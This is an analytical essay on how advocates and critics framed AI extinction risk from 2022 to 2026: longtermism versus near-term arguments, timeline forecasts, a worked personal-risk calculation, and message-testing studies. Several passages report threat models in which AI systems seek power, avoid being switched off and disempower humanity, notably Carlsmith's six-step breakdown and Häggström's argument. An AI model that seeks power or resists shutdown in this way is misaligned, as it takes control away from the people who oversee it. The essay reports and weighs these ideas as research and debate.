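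The first of two public statements that spring was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and published it on 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed.

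The letter gives no date for AGI, and the only length of time it specifies is the six-month pause. It describes existing systems as "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and the race between laboratories as already out of control. It describes the worst outcome more loosely, in a question about whether to develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The letter's answer is "That point is now." Someone could accept this claim about when to act while believing that AGI was thirty years off.

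The letter does not use the word "extinction" or mention future generations, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its notes. It promises a "flourishing future", but the benefit it describes is a long "AI summer" in which society has time to adapt. The notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* next to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by AI ethics researchers.

The letter did rest on a forecast. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the institute said it was assuming that AGI is possible "and sooner than many expected", but acknowledged that this might be wrong. It also affirmed its concern about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, which were the focus of AI ethics researchers' attacks on the letter.

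Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. Hinton thought the danger was at least as close as Bengio did, but he refused to sign. He told Allyn that if the research stopped in America, it would happen in China, and he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

### The one-sentence statement

Hinton did sign the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May. In its single sentence, the signatories call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

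This time the danger is explicit, but the statement gives no time horizon and doesn't mention future generations. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes a date less necessary, because governments prepare for both without knowing when either will happen. The introduction above the statement refers to "important and urgent risks from AI", but that phrase covers a broad range of risks, not extinction in particular.

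Leaving so much out probably made the sentence easier to sign. People could endorse it for the sake of future generations or, if they rejected longtermism, for the sake of those already alive, whether they expected AGI in five years or fifty. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many senior researchers took extinction seriously, but almost no evidence of when they thought it might happen.

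In the centre's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks contrasted "immediate AI risks", such as misinformation and malicious use, with the risk that "future AIs" could threaten human existence. He said that it was "not too early" to set up safeguards, which suggests that the danger had not yet arrived. The release does not call the risk of extinction either long-term or near-term.

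### LeCun's dissent

IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that LeCun did not sign the statement. He had as much claim to authority as Hinton and Bengio, so anyone who believed them because of what they had built had to explain why the same credentials did not count for him.

LeCun had already set out his technical reasons in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of data and still make mistakes that a teenager would not. LeCun attributed the difference to a *world model*, an internal model of how the world behaves, which lets people and animals predict what an action will do before they try it. He argued that planning and common sense depend on a world model and that enlarging existing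 language models would not produce one, which would mean that Hinton's digital networks lacked something besides size.

LeCun thought that machines would surpass people one day, but he told the BBC in June 2023 that this was many years off. He compared asking how to make such machines safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets very reliable, and he expected the same of AI.

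Bengio, Hinton and LeCun may have disagreed less about dates than their public quarrel suggested. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, too, now considered a few years to a couple of decades plausible. "Many years" fits the far end of that range. Twenty years can seem remote to an engineer deciding what to build next, while Karnofsky had called the same period urgent for a funder. Bengio also said that he and LeCun agreed current systems lacked something needed for reasoning, whereas Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

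Bengio and LeCun differed over how soon someone would find the missing piece, and neither could show he was right. LeCun had the advantage of specifying what larger language models would fail to do. But researchers had been wrong about the limits of scale before, including those who called scaling "not the path forward" shortly before GPT-3 appeared.

Engineers made turbojets safe partly by studying the ones that failed. Bengio's testimony gives a reason not to rely on that method for AI. People tend to close the loopholes in a machine's goals only after it has exploited them, and with a system more capable than its makers, he warned, "we may only have a few chances".

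## The argument that extinction risk from AI is a near-term concern

More than a year before Hinton and Bengio warned about AI without resting their case on distant generations, several writers in and around effective altruism had argued that this was the right way to do it. They said there is a good chance that AGI will arrive within the lifetime of people now alive, and a real chance that it will then kill everyone, including the listener and the listener's family and friends. A person can accept this argument without giving any weight to people born in the year 3000.

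In symbols, for someone who is still alive when AGI arrives:

chance of dying from AI by year T = P(AGI by year T) × P(everyone dies, given AGI)

Both probabilities on the right are matters of fact, and neither depends on the moral value of future people. If the argument works, anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2022. He thought a pitch for effective altruism's main priorities needed at least one of two claims: that AI has a 1% or greater chance of causing extinction within his lifetime, or that an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% or greater chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%, well above that threshold. He argued that such small probabilities matter because people expect the risk from bridges and planes to be far below 0.1%. Nanda worked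 on AI safety full time, although he doubted total utilitarianism, cared more about living people than about those in the distant future and did not really consider himself a longtermist.

Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* followed in April. After a reader pointed out the resemblance, Alexander apologised to Nanda for "accidentally plagiarizing him". He started from Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2052. He wrote that anyone under about fifty might therefore be killed by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Introductions to the subject tended to begin instead with the moral standing of descendants in the year 30,000.

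These writers complained, often in the same paragraph, that the "long-term" label was inaccurate and that it put people off. The evidence for the two complaints is quite different.

### Was the label inaccurate?

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022), published under a pseudonym in July 2022, made the bluntest statement of the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The author disliked hearing AI safety called a longtermist cause, arguing that the case for it followed from common-sense morality and a few factual beliefs. One reader objected that the label still seemed to fit, since longtermists wanted to work on AI safety and many other people did not. Another, Vaughn Papenhausen, replied that the label could mean either that longtermists have strong reasons to care about AI, which nobody in the exchange denied, or that only longtermists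 do, which was the claim the author was attacking.

*What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an August 2022 essay by the journalist Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring, brought the point to readers outside the effective altruism movement. Yglesias wrote that effective altruism had begun as a challenge to people's values. Nobody disputes that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, but Americans had to be persuaded to care about Burundi. With AI, the difficulty is convincing people of the facts. Yglesias imagined a researcher studying a programme to hand out mosquito nets who discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. The researcher would need to convince everyone that the parasite was real, but wouldn't need to win them over to the philosophy of charity that had led to the mosquito nets.

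Yglesias contrasted this with a conclusion that does depend on longtermism. If climate change had a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would cut that chance to 0.0001%, a certain kind of longtermist would have to approve of the killing, which most people would find very odd. He thought the people worried about AI were not reasoning this way. They had looked for risks to the far future and found what they believed was a large risk in the next 20 to 40 years.

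By 2023, the wording of some warnings had changed. In 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark, together with Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, wrote that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). Tegmark (2023) wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that superintelligence "isn't a 'long-term' issue" and was closer than climate change or most people's retirement planning. He cited Hinton's new forecast, GPT-4's abilities and a prediction market forecast that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AGI.

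In June 2024, Häggström made the most direct proposal about the vocabulary, which was to abandon the terms "near-term" and "long-term". Many academics still used them to distinguish AI ethics from AI safety, but he thought this had become misleading now that forecasts often ran to less than ten years. He wrote that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion". His objection was about accuracy and did not depend on whether the old label was persuasive.

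Häggström also noted that forecasts of AGI were shorter closer to San Francisco, where the leading companies are. People there may see the newest systems first, or people who expect AGI soon may go to work there. Researchers in general expected AGI later, but even the respondents to Grace's autumn 2023 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2027, which is hard to describe as "long-term". That doesn't make "near-term" accurate, and Häggström did not suggest using it.

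"Within my lifetime" is a much easier test to meet than "within this decade", a difference that the 2022 writers mostly overlooked. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' 50% date was 2061, when someone who was 23 at the time of the survey would be 68. By the lifetime test, the risk already concerned living people before anyone's forecast had shortened. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar observation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked about catastrophe by 2070, half a century away, because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. Shorter forecasts extended the argument to older people and raised the odds that everyone else would face the risk in their lifetimes, but the young could have made the argument without them.

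In October 2025, Tegmark told The World that people had more or less stopped saying superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, and that almost all leaders in the field expected it "in our lifetime" (*Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). He campaigns on the issue, and this was his own impression of the field rather than a survey result.

### Did the label put people off?

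The July 2022 author had watched newcomers to effective altruism hear about AI through longtermism and then get stuck arguing about whether future people matter and whether it makes sense to act on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. Some asked whether AI safety was a case of *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price. Those who resolved these questions still had to decide whether AI was dangerous. Nanda thought that each extra premise risked losing the listener, and that a speaker who could introduce only one strange idea should choose the probability of extinction.

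Alexander added that talking about existential risk focuses objections on the question that most needs an answer, whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon. He said it also protects speakers from the charge of caring more about hypothetical people than about those suffering now. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say so if longtermism motivated them.

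As an example of how the label could hide what people were doing, he pointed out that the typical pandemic project supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's grant-makers, aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. One reader, who had co-written a 2020 research agenda on AI and "human existential safety", said he had chosen that phrase because he did not see the danger as a distant concern that people could put off. So some researchers had started to avoid the "long-term" label before the forecasts of 2022.

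The evidence about which framing works better is anecdotal and conflicting. In the comments under Alexander's post, one person who had talked to many university students and organisers said these people had serious doubts about longtermism as a philosophy but none about trying to survive the next hundred years. Another, who talked to newcomers fairly often, found it much easier to interest them in longtermism than to convince them that AI might personally kill them. MacAskill answered that it wasn't obvious which phrase worked better. When Yglesias tried the lifetime version on a general audience, a reader complained under his essay that he might as well write about a cult's new evidence that its god was coming to destroy the world. The reader thought the prediction was absurd, not that extinction didn't matter, and a plainer label doesn't address that objection.

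Two years later, Herd (2024) made a stronger version of the persuasion argument in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*. He wrote that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about AI should focus on the near future. He had also noticed that people would say AGI wouldn't kill anyone, then reveal in conversation that they thought so mainly because they didn't expect it in their lifetimes. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about danger is disagreement about when AGI will arrive, and there is little use in discussing the danger until that is settled.

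Herd relied on his own conversations too. But if he is right about the twenty years, the 2022 pitch had a weakness. It usually cited a forecast with a median of 2052, and on his account thirty years is too far away for most people to care about. The pitch would have persuaded them only once forecasts fell to about ten years.

Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, criticized the July 2022 author's username, "AISafetyIsNotLongtermist". He said that a name like this pushed the site toward tribalism because every later comment would remind readers which side the commenter was on. The author accepted the criticism.

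### The chance of dying young

The July 2022 post quantified the personal danger from AI. Its author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, estimated how likely he was to die in the next 30 years, and from what causes. He took a forecast of when AGI would arrive from Cotra's 2020 report and an estimate of how likely it was to end in catastrophe from Carlsmith's report.

Carlsmith broke the danger into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

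1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power over people would achieve (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
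4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying all six gives about 5%. Leaving out the first gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI is feasible:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

The July 2022 author multiplied this 7.9% by Cotra's probability that AGI would arrive in each year, then added up the years to 2052. Her forecast gives a little under a 50% chance by then, so the total is

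0.47 × 0.079 ≈ 0.037

or 3.7%. British life tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else over the same period. If he did die within 30 years, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. The 5.3% covers accidents, suicide, cancer and everything else, and no single one of them is likely to come near 3.7%, which is how the post got its title.

A LessWrong commenter called nostalgebraist found two problems. The first was that the spreadsheet counted some deaths twice. Someone who dies in a car crash in 2030 can't also die from AI in 2045, so each year's figure should have been multiplied by the chance that he was still alive. Nostalgebraist and the author agreed that this makes little difference. About 95% of men his age will survive the 30 years in any case, so the correction can't lower 3.7% below about 3.5%, or 41% below about 40%.

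The other problem was with the 41% figure itself. Dying young is unlikely, even on the author's assumptions. Anyone who does die young will probably die of something that kills young people, such as being hit by a bus, rather than of Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason for a young man to worry about buses and forget about Alzheimer's. According to nostalgebraist, the statistic would be a sensible guide only for someone who placed no value on his life after 2052.

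The author conceded most of this. He agreed that self-interest alone did not justify working on AI safety, since one person's effect on the risk is minuscule, and said he had wanted an "emotionally visceral" way to make an obvious point. His one good reply was that a young man killed by a bus loses perhaps 60 years, whereas someone who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. But that is a reason to count the years lost, which the 41% figure doesn't do. The result would still be serious but much less startling as a headline. If AI killed him at about 40 and he lost about 40 years, a 3.7% chance of that would reduce his life expectancy by roughly a year and a half.

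Other weaknesses come from combining the two reports. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world and Carlsmith defined his systems by their abilities, but the calculation treats both as "AGI". It also places the catastrophe in the year AGI arrives. Carlsmith allowed until 2070 and did not assume a sudden takeover, so some of his 7.9% should fall after 2052. On the other hand, he had raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10% in May 2022, two months before the post appeared. The new estimate implies a chance of catastrophe given AGI above 10%, even if he had become certain that such systems would exist by 2070.

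### What the argument needs besides short timelines

The July 2022 author thought the two figures he had taken from others were too low. His own guesses were a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI and a median AGI arrival date of 2040. Together they imply a 12.5% chance of catastrophe by 2040, more than twice his chance of dying from everything else by 2052. The table changes one input at a time to show how much the result depends on each. The natural death rate stays at 5.3% throughout, and the last column is AI's share of deaths within the 30 years.

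| What changes | AGI by about 2050 | Catastrophe, given AGI | Chance of death from AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 41% |
| Cotra's shorter forecast of August 2022 | 60% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 47% |
| The tournament superforecasters' date for AGI | 21% | 7.9% | 1.7% | 24% |
| The author's own view of the danger | 47% | 25% | 12% | 69% |
| A sceptic's view of the danger | 47% | 1% | 0.5% | 8% |

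Cotra's ten-year revision barely changes the result, though news of this kind did the most to change how people talked about AI. Even with the superforecasters' much later dates, AI still accounts for about a quarter of early deaths. The estimate of how dangerous AGI would be matters more than its timing, because informed people disagree about the danger by a factor of 25 or more. Someone who expects AGI in five years but thinks it will almost certainly be harmless has little reason to worry about extinction in the near term.

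The near-term argument depends more on the probability of catastrophe than the longtermist argument did. A commenter under Alexander's post pointed out that for a longtermist, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI in the next 30 years would make it one of the most important problems in the world, perhaps the most important. The appeal to one's own life works only if the chance is around 1% or more. He thought the published arguments for such figures were brittle, and said Cotra's report plainly left out many variables. His own estimate came from a feeling developed over years of work on the subject, which he admitted was hard to convey to others. The 2022 writers no longer relied on a disputed moral premise, but they had to defend a higher probability of extinction.

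How large the risk must be depends on what it is compared with. Another commenter, who taught introductory courses on effective altruism, asked students to convert the risk into average deaths per year. A 10% chance of everyone dying within a century comes to about 7 million deaths a year, or 17 times the toll of malaria. At 1% it is 700,000, still more than malaria kills. At 0.1% it is 70,000, which he considered a real problem but not one that should take resources from likelier ones. By this test, Nanda's 1% threshold for AI is about right.

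Tegmark cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Häggström argued that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still have goals that are useless or harmful to people, and that nearly any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. He granted that he had not proved this, but thought it had enough support that ignoring it would be foolish. Carlsmith gave the most detailed reasons for hope. AI systems might first fail in smaller ways, by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people might contain those failures and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. He noted that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. Partly for these reasons, he gave only a 40% chance that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity.

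Carlsmith's 7.9% was his estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He counted extinction as one of the ways this might happen, but he also thought an AI system could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. In the comments on the July 2022 post, Vladimir Nesov described a future in which AI trained on human writing picks up enough human values to keep people alive and reasonably well, but takes the rest of the universe for itself. People living through that might not notice much harm. Most of the loss would be the future that humanity's descendants could have had, so counting it as a catastrophe requires caring about those descendants.

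## The argument for keeping the longtermist label

William MacAskill had futures like Nesov's in mind when he defended the word "longtermism" in August 2022, in a long comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. His book *What We Owe the Future* brought the idea to a general audience that month, so he had an obvious stake in the word. But he accepted much of what Alexander had said. He thought a sane world would do far more about global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, and he wanted the movement to try both "existential risk" and "longtermism" and see how each caught on. He leaned towards "longtermism" because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

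### Goals and means

Alexander had argued that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree about what to do, since both are mostly trying to get humanity safely through the next hundred years. If so, there is little point in asking the public to accept an extra moral premise. MacAskill doubted that the two groups agreed even at the time. He also thought any agreement could end as more money flowed into the work or as the evidence changed.

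His principle was that advocates should promote goals rather than means. For a longtermist, the goal is to protect future generations, and preventing an AI catastrophe is one means to it. If a war breaks out, a new technology appears or forecasts of transformative AI change, someone who shares the goal can switch to other work, but someone who has accepted only the means has no reason to.

MacAskill gave two examples of campaigns that promoted means rather than ends. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to what he considers one of the best clean technologies.

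He also advised people to promote the ideas they were least likely to abandon within ten years. For him, that meant longtermism, but not strong longtermism. He acknowledged that others might be more confident about the importance of transformative AI.

The principle counts against the near-term pitch only if the person making it sees preventing extinction as just a means. For Nanda, keeping living people alive was the goal. One reader replied to MacAskill that even after someone accepts longtermism, the whole argument about AI still has to be made. The reader also couldn't see how spreading concern for the far future would help much if AGI was less than twenty years away.

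### Three predictions

MacAskill predicted three ways in which a pitch based on extinction alone could go wrong.

One argument for keeping the label was that dropping it would lead people to neglect bad futures in which humanity survives. For example, engineers might solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, and the operators might then use it to make their own poor values permanent. MacAskill thought humanity could lose a large share of the future's expected value this way. People alive today would have selfish reasons to resist a cruel dictator, but much less reason to worry about a comfortable society that settled on mistaken values for the next million years.

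He also feared that the pitch would create accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster. It might persuade someone who cares only about the present generation that AI is enormously important, and they might then notice how much they could gain from it, perhaps even "a digital immortality of bliss". If they thought the risk was small by comparison, they would want the technology as soon as possible. MacAskill said this view was already common in Silicon Valley. A longtermist has more reason to wait, because Bostrom calculated in 2003 that delay would lose far less value than extinction.

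This prediction is plausible because the recruit doesn't have to be mistaken. An older person who expects to die before a cautious programme is finished could reasonably prefer a faster, riskier one, a trade-off that Bostrom modelled in 2026. It is less clear that the pitch has produced many accelerationists, since plenty of people in Silicon Valley wanted faster AI before they heard it.

Finally, MacAskill predicted what would happen if AI progress slowed considerably over the following ten years and extinction no longer looked close. He expected longtermists to move on to the next-best way of helping future generations, and recruits who had joined out of fear for their own lives to drift off and do "whatever instead". The people who had raised the alarm would be left with a bad reputation. Progress had not slowed by late 2026, so this prediction remains untested. The worry was reasonable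 when he wrote, because the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI had moved later for a year before it fell, and a campaign that relied on the earlier date would have looked foolish.

### Barnes on "global catastrophic risks"

By late 2023, "global catastrophic risk" (GCR) was also spreading as a replacement for "longtermism". In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023), Tom Barnes, a member of the effective altruism movement, wrote that over about six months its organisations had begun to use GCRs instead of longtermism to justify work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that some had renamed teams to match. He expected the new term to attract more donors and workers, which he welcomed, but thought the movement would lose some valuable work and become less honest.

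Dropping the longtermist label most threatened work that matters mainly because of what comes after a catastrophe. The new term covers both disasters humanity could recover from and those it could not, and the difference between them is enormously important to longtermists. A reader of Alexander's post had made the same point about bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation, which are hard to justify if the aim is just to reduce deaths.

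The new term also doesn't cover how well the survivors do. Barnes supposed that preventing extinction might raise humanity from 0% of its potential to 1%. Raising it from 1% to 100% would then be worth 99 times as much, but a movement devoted only to preventing catastrophes would have no reason to try.

One respondent agreed that this mattered but blamed the longtermists themselves. The respondent argued that they had focused so heavily on extinction that they had neglected smaller catastrophes and other ways of improving the long-run future, and that a change of label might correct this. This is a good objection, because if people who used the word "longtermism" every day neglected such work, keeping the word would not be enough to protect it.

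Barnes objected on grounds of honesty too, because he thought it was bad practice to persuade people to do something for one reason while hiding that you wanted it for another. He believed the change was almost entirely about public relations and found it "somewhat deceptive". He also wrote that it was disorienting to watch the movement promote MacAskill's book so enthusiastically and then all but disown the longtermist label with hardly any explanation.

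Concealing the reason also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose preventing global catastrophes is the best use of money only if longtermism is true, and longtermism is false. Impartial donors should then give to help people or animals alive today, but donors who never heard the longtermist argument won't know they have a reason to switch. Barnes suspected that reducing the suffering of farmed animals did more for present welfare than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, though he said he hadn't done the calculations.

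Several people denied that the new term concealed anything. One worked on technical AI safety without being a longtermist and expected more people like that to join. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, said the organization had adopted the term so that donors could support the same work for different reasons. The researcher added that it would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists.

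Another reply turned the accusation around, calling the earlier pitches by Nanda and Alexander more dishonest because they warned listeners that they might die, even though longtermists seriously cared only about disasters that left almost nobody alive. This is unfair to Nanda, who had been open about his doubts. Barnes's charge likewise applies only to speakers who hold longtermist reasons and hide them. It implies that those speakers should be open about their reasons, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt the label.

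### Which words persuade

MacAskill thought that people immersed in a set of ideas were bad at guessing how newcomers would react, so he cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research group that often works for effective altruist organisations. The educated general public responded a fair amount better to the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk". The three most popular messages were about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the odds that one's children or grandchildren would face some disaster, and a good future for their descendants. When respondents rated how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this result was very informative.

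He concluded that longtermism, in its weaker form, probably did slightly better than existential risk. That is a generous reading of the results. A reader pointed out that two of the three winning messages were mainly about risk, and asked for a link to the study, having found none. Rethink's later request on the funding site Manifund, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, lists the tests among its commissions, most of which were private. There seems to be no public account of how many people took part or how Rethink chose them. Under Barnes's post, a commenter familiar with the tests said that Rethink had not designed them, or its other private work, to compare the labels directly.

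Rethink Priorities made that comparison in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), which reports three pilot studies. In one, about 1,400 American adults rated short descriptions of eight causes, each with a moderate and a more controversial version. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the other was about threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the difference varied a great deal between causes. The two AI descriptions also differ in several ways, so the result can't show how much the word "extinction" itself lowered the ratings.

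In another study, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,100 American adults on how much they liked various ideas, using a seven-point scale. Of these, 690 saw only the names of the ideas, 696 saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had exactly the same description. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, and respondents chose it most often as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three.

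In the remaining study, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and particular causes, each presented with a name and a description. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

These results count against MacAskill's guess, but not as heavily as the ranking suggests. The average of 4.75 is above the neutral point of 4, so the British respondents mildly liked longtermism. Each person rated several items, which encourages comparison. Liking an idea is also different from donating to it or changing careers for it. The American study used an abstract description of longtermism, which referred to effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk named pandemics and nuclear war. The name "longtermism"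 may put people off because it sounds like an ideology, which could explain why "long-term risk" had done well in the earlier tests.

MacAskill was right that such results are hard to predict. Rethink set up six prediction markets on its findings, and four favoured the wrong answer. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025), a follow-up on slogans for effective altruism, found that American adults consistently preferred other phrases to "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book. It did not test "longtermism", so the 2024 result still needs to be replicated.

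Blunt warnings about extinction have not done well either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Together with the British result, this suggests that people like the idea of making AI safe but respond poorly when the reason given is the far future or the end of humanity.

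### Surviving into a poor future

Since 2025, MacAskill has developed the worry about bad futures without extinction into a larger argument. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, divides the value of the future into two factors:

expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if humanity survives

"Surviving" here means avoiding any event this century that leaves the future with almost no value, including a takeover by worthless AI systems that leaves people alive. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is therefore 8% of that best future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the threats in place but making the future after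 survival as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the two guesses. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill's plain summary of the series, concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. If the chance of surviving were only 10%, and the other figure stayed the same, solving either problem would gain the same 9 points. The calculation also compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that it is hard to make progress on the quality of the future, and he says only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

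MacAskill also expects other people to focus on survival and neglect the quality of the future, because most of them badly want to avoid dying. According to Forethought, Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Alexander had cited the same desire as a reason to leave longtermism out of the pitch. MacAskill uses it to argue that longtermists are needed most for the problems it doesn't motivate people to solve.

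*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Guive Assadi, argues that even a strong longtermist should not concentrate solely on existential risk. It splits the value of an action into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also be authoritarian enough to make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. Setting K₀ at 1 gives

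(1.00 − 0.99) × 1 + 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

so the government does more harm than good, although it lowers existential risk. They think similar choices could arise this century, when governments or companies may settle the legal rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and who controls AGI. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that most settlements bad enough to worry about would cost over 90% of the future's value and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. To that extent the older concept already covers them, although a pitch about everyone dying still does not.

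Longtermists seem to have shifted in this direction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggested that alignment now looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, while AI companies and the American government gave more reason to fear that a few people would seize extreme power. If she is right, longtermists kept their goal and changed the means, as MacAskill had recommended. But she suspected that fashion had also contributed, and she doubted that anyone could predictably influence the distant future except by preventing extinction, because the effects of most actions fade within centuries.

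MacAskill replied that AI safety had never mainly been about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He said that if AI took control from humanity, some kind of civilisation would still spread to the stars, and he put the chance of the human species surviving past 2100 at more than 50%, perhaps 80% or more. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems that slightly wanted to do so would be enough. Other commenters on Hutchinson's post disagreed, and one thought extinction was the most likely result of losing control.

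If MacAskill is right, "AI might kill you and everyone you know" overstates the danger to the listener, even if one accepts his fears about AI. He also thinks that in most such futures people in general would feel fairly content with what had happened, much as Nesov imagined.

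## The critics' argument that the short forecasts were speculative and the new label a rebranding

Alexander and MacAskill both believed in the danger but disagreed about what to call it. Many researchers who study the harm AI already does rejected both the belief and the wording. They suspected that safety advocates had dropped the word "longtermism" but kept its priorities, funders and people. They also argued that nobody had good grounds to say AGI was close, and that talk of extinction took attention from people whom AI was already hurting. Critics often made these charges together, but each needs different evidence. For instance, safety advocates could have rebranded themselves even if AGI was close.

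### Old priorities under a new name

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism before most of the forecasts shortened. In *Against longtermism*, Torres recalls publishing a book in defence of the general idea, but now calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres gave the reasons in an earlier essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). It opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds existential-risk research, that climate change won't be an existential risk unless warming runs out of control.

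Torres thought the remark followed from longtermist arithmetic. Suppose 10²³ people could one day live in our part of the universe. Helping 0.00000000001% of them would then mean helping

10²³ × 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰

or 10 billion people, ten times as many as the billion whom the same effort might lift out of extreme poverty today. MacAskill and another philosopher, Hilary Greaves, had calculated that if 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres asked readers to imagine one button that saves a million living people and another that makes this tiny reduction. On the longtermist view, they would have to toss a coin.

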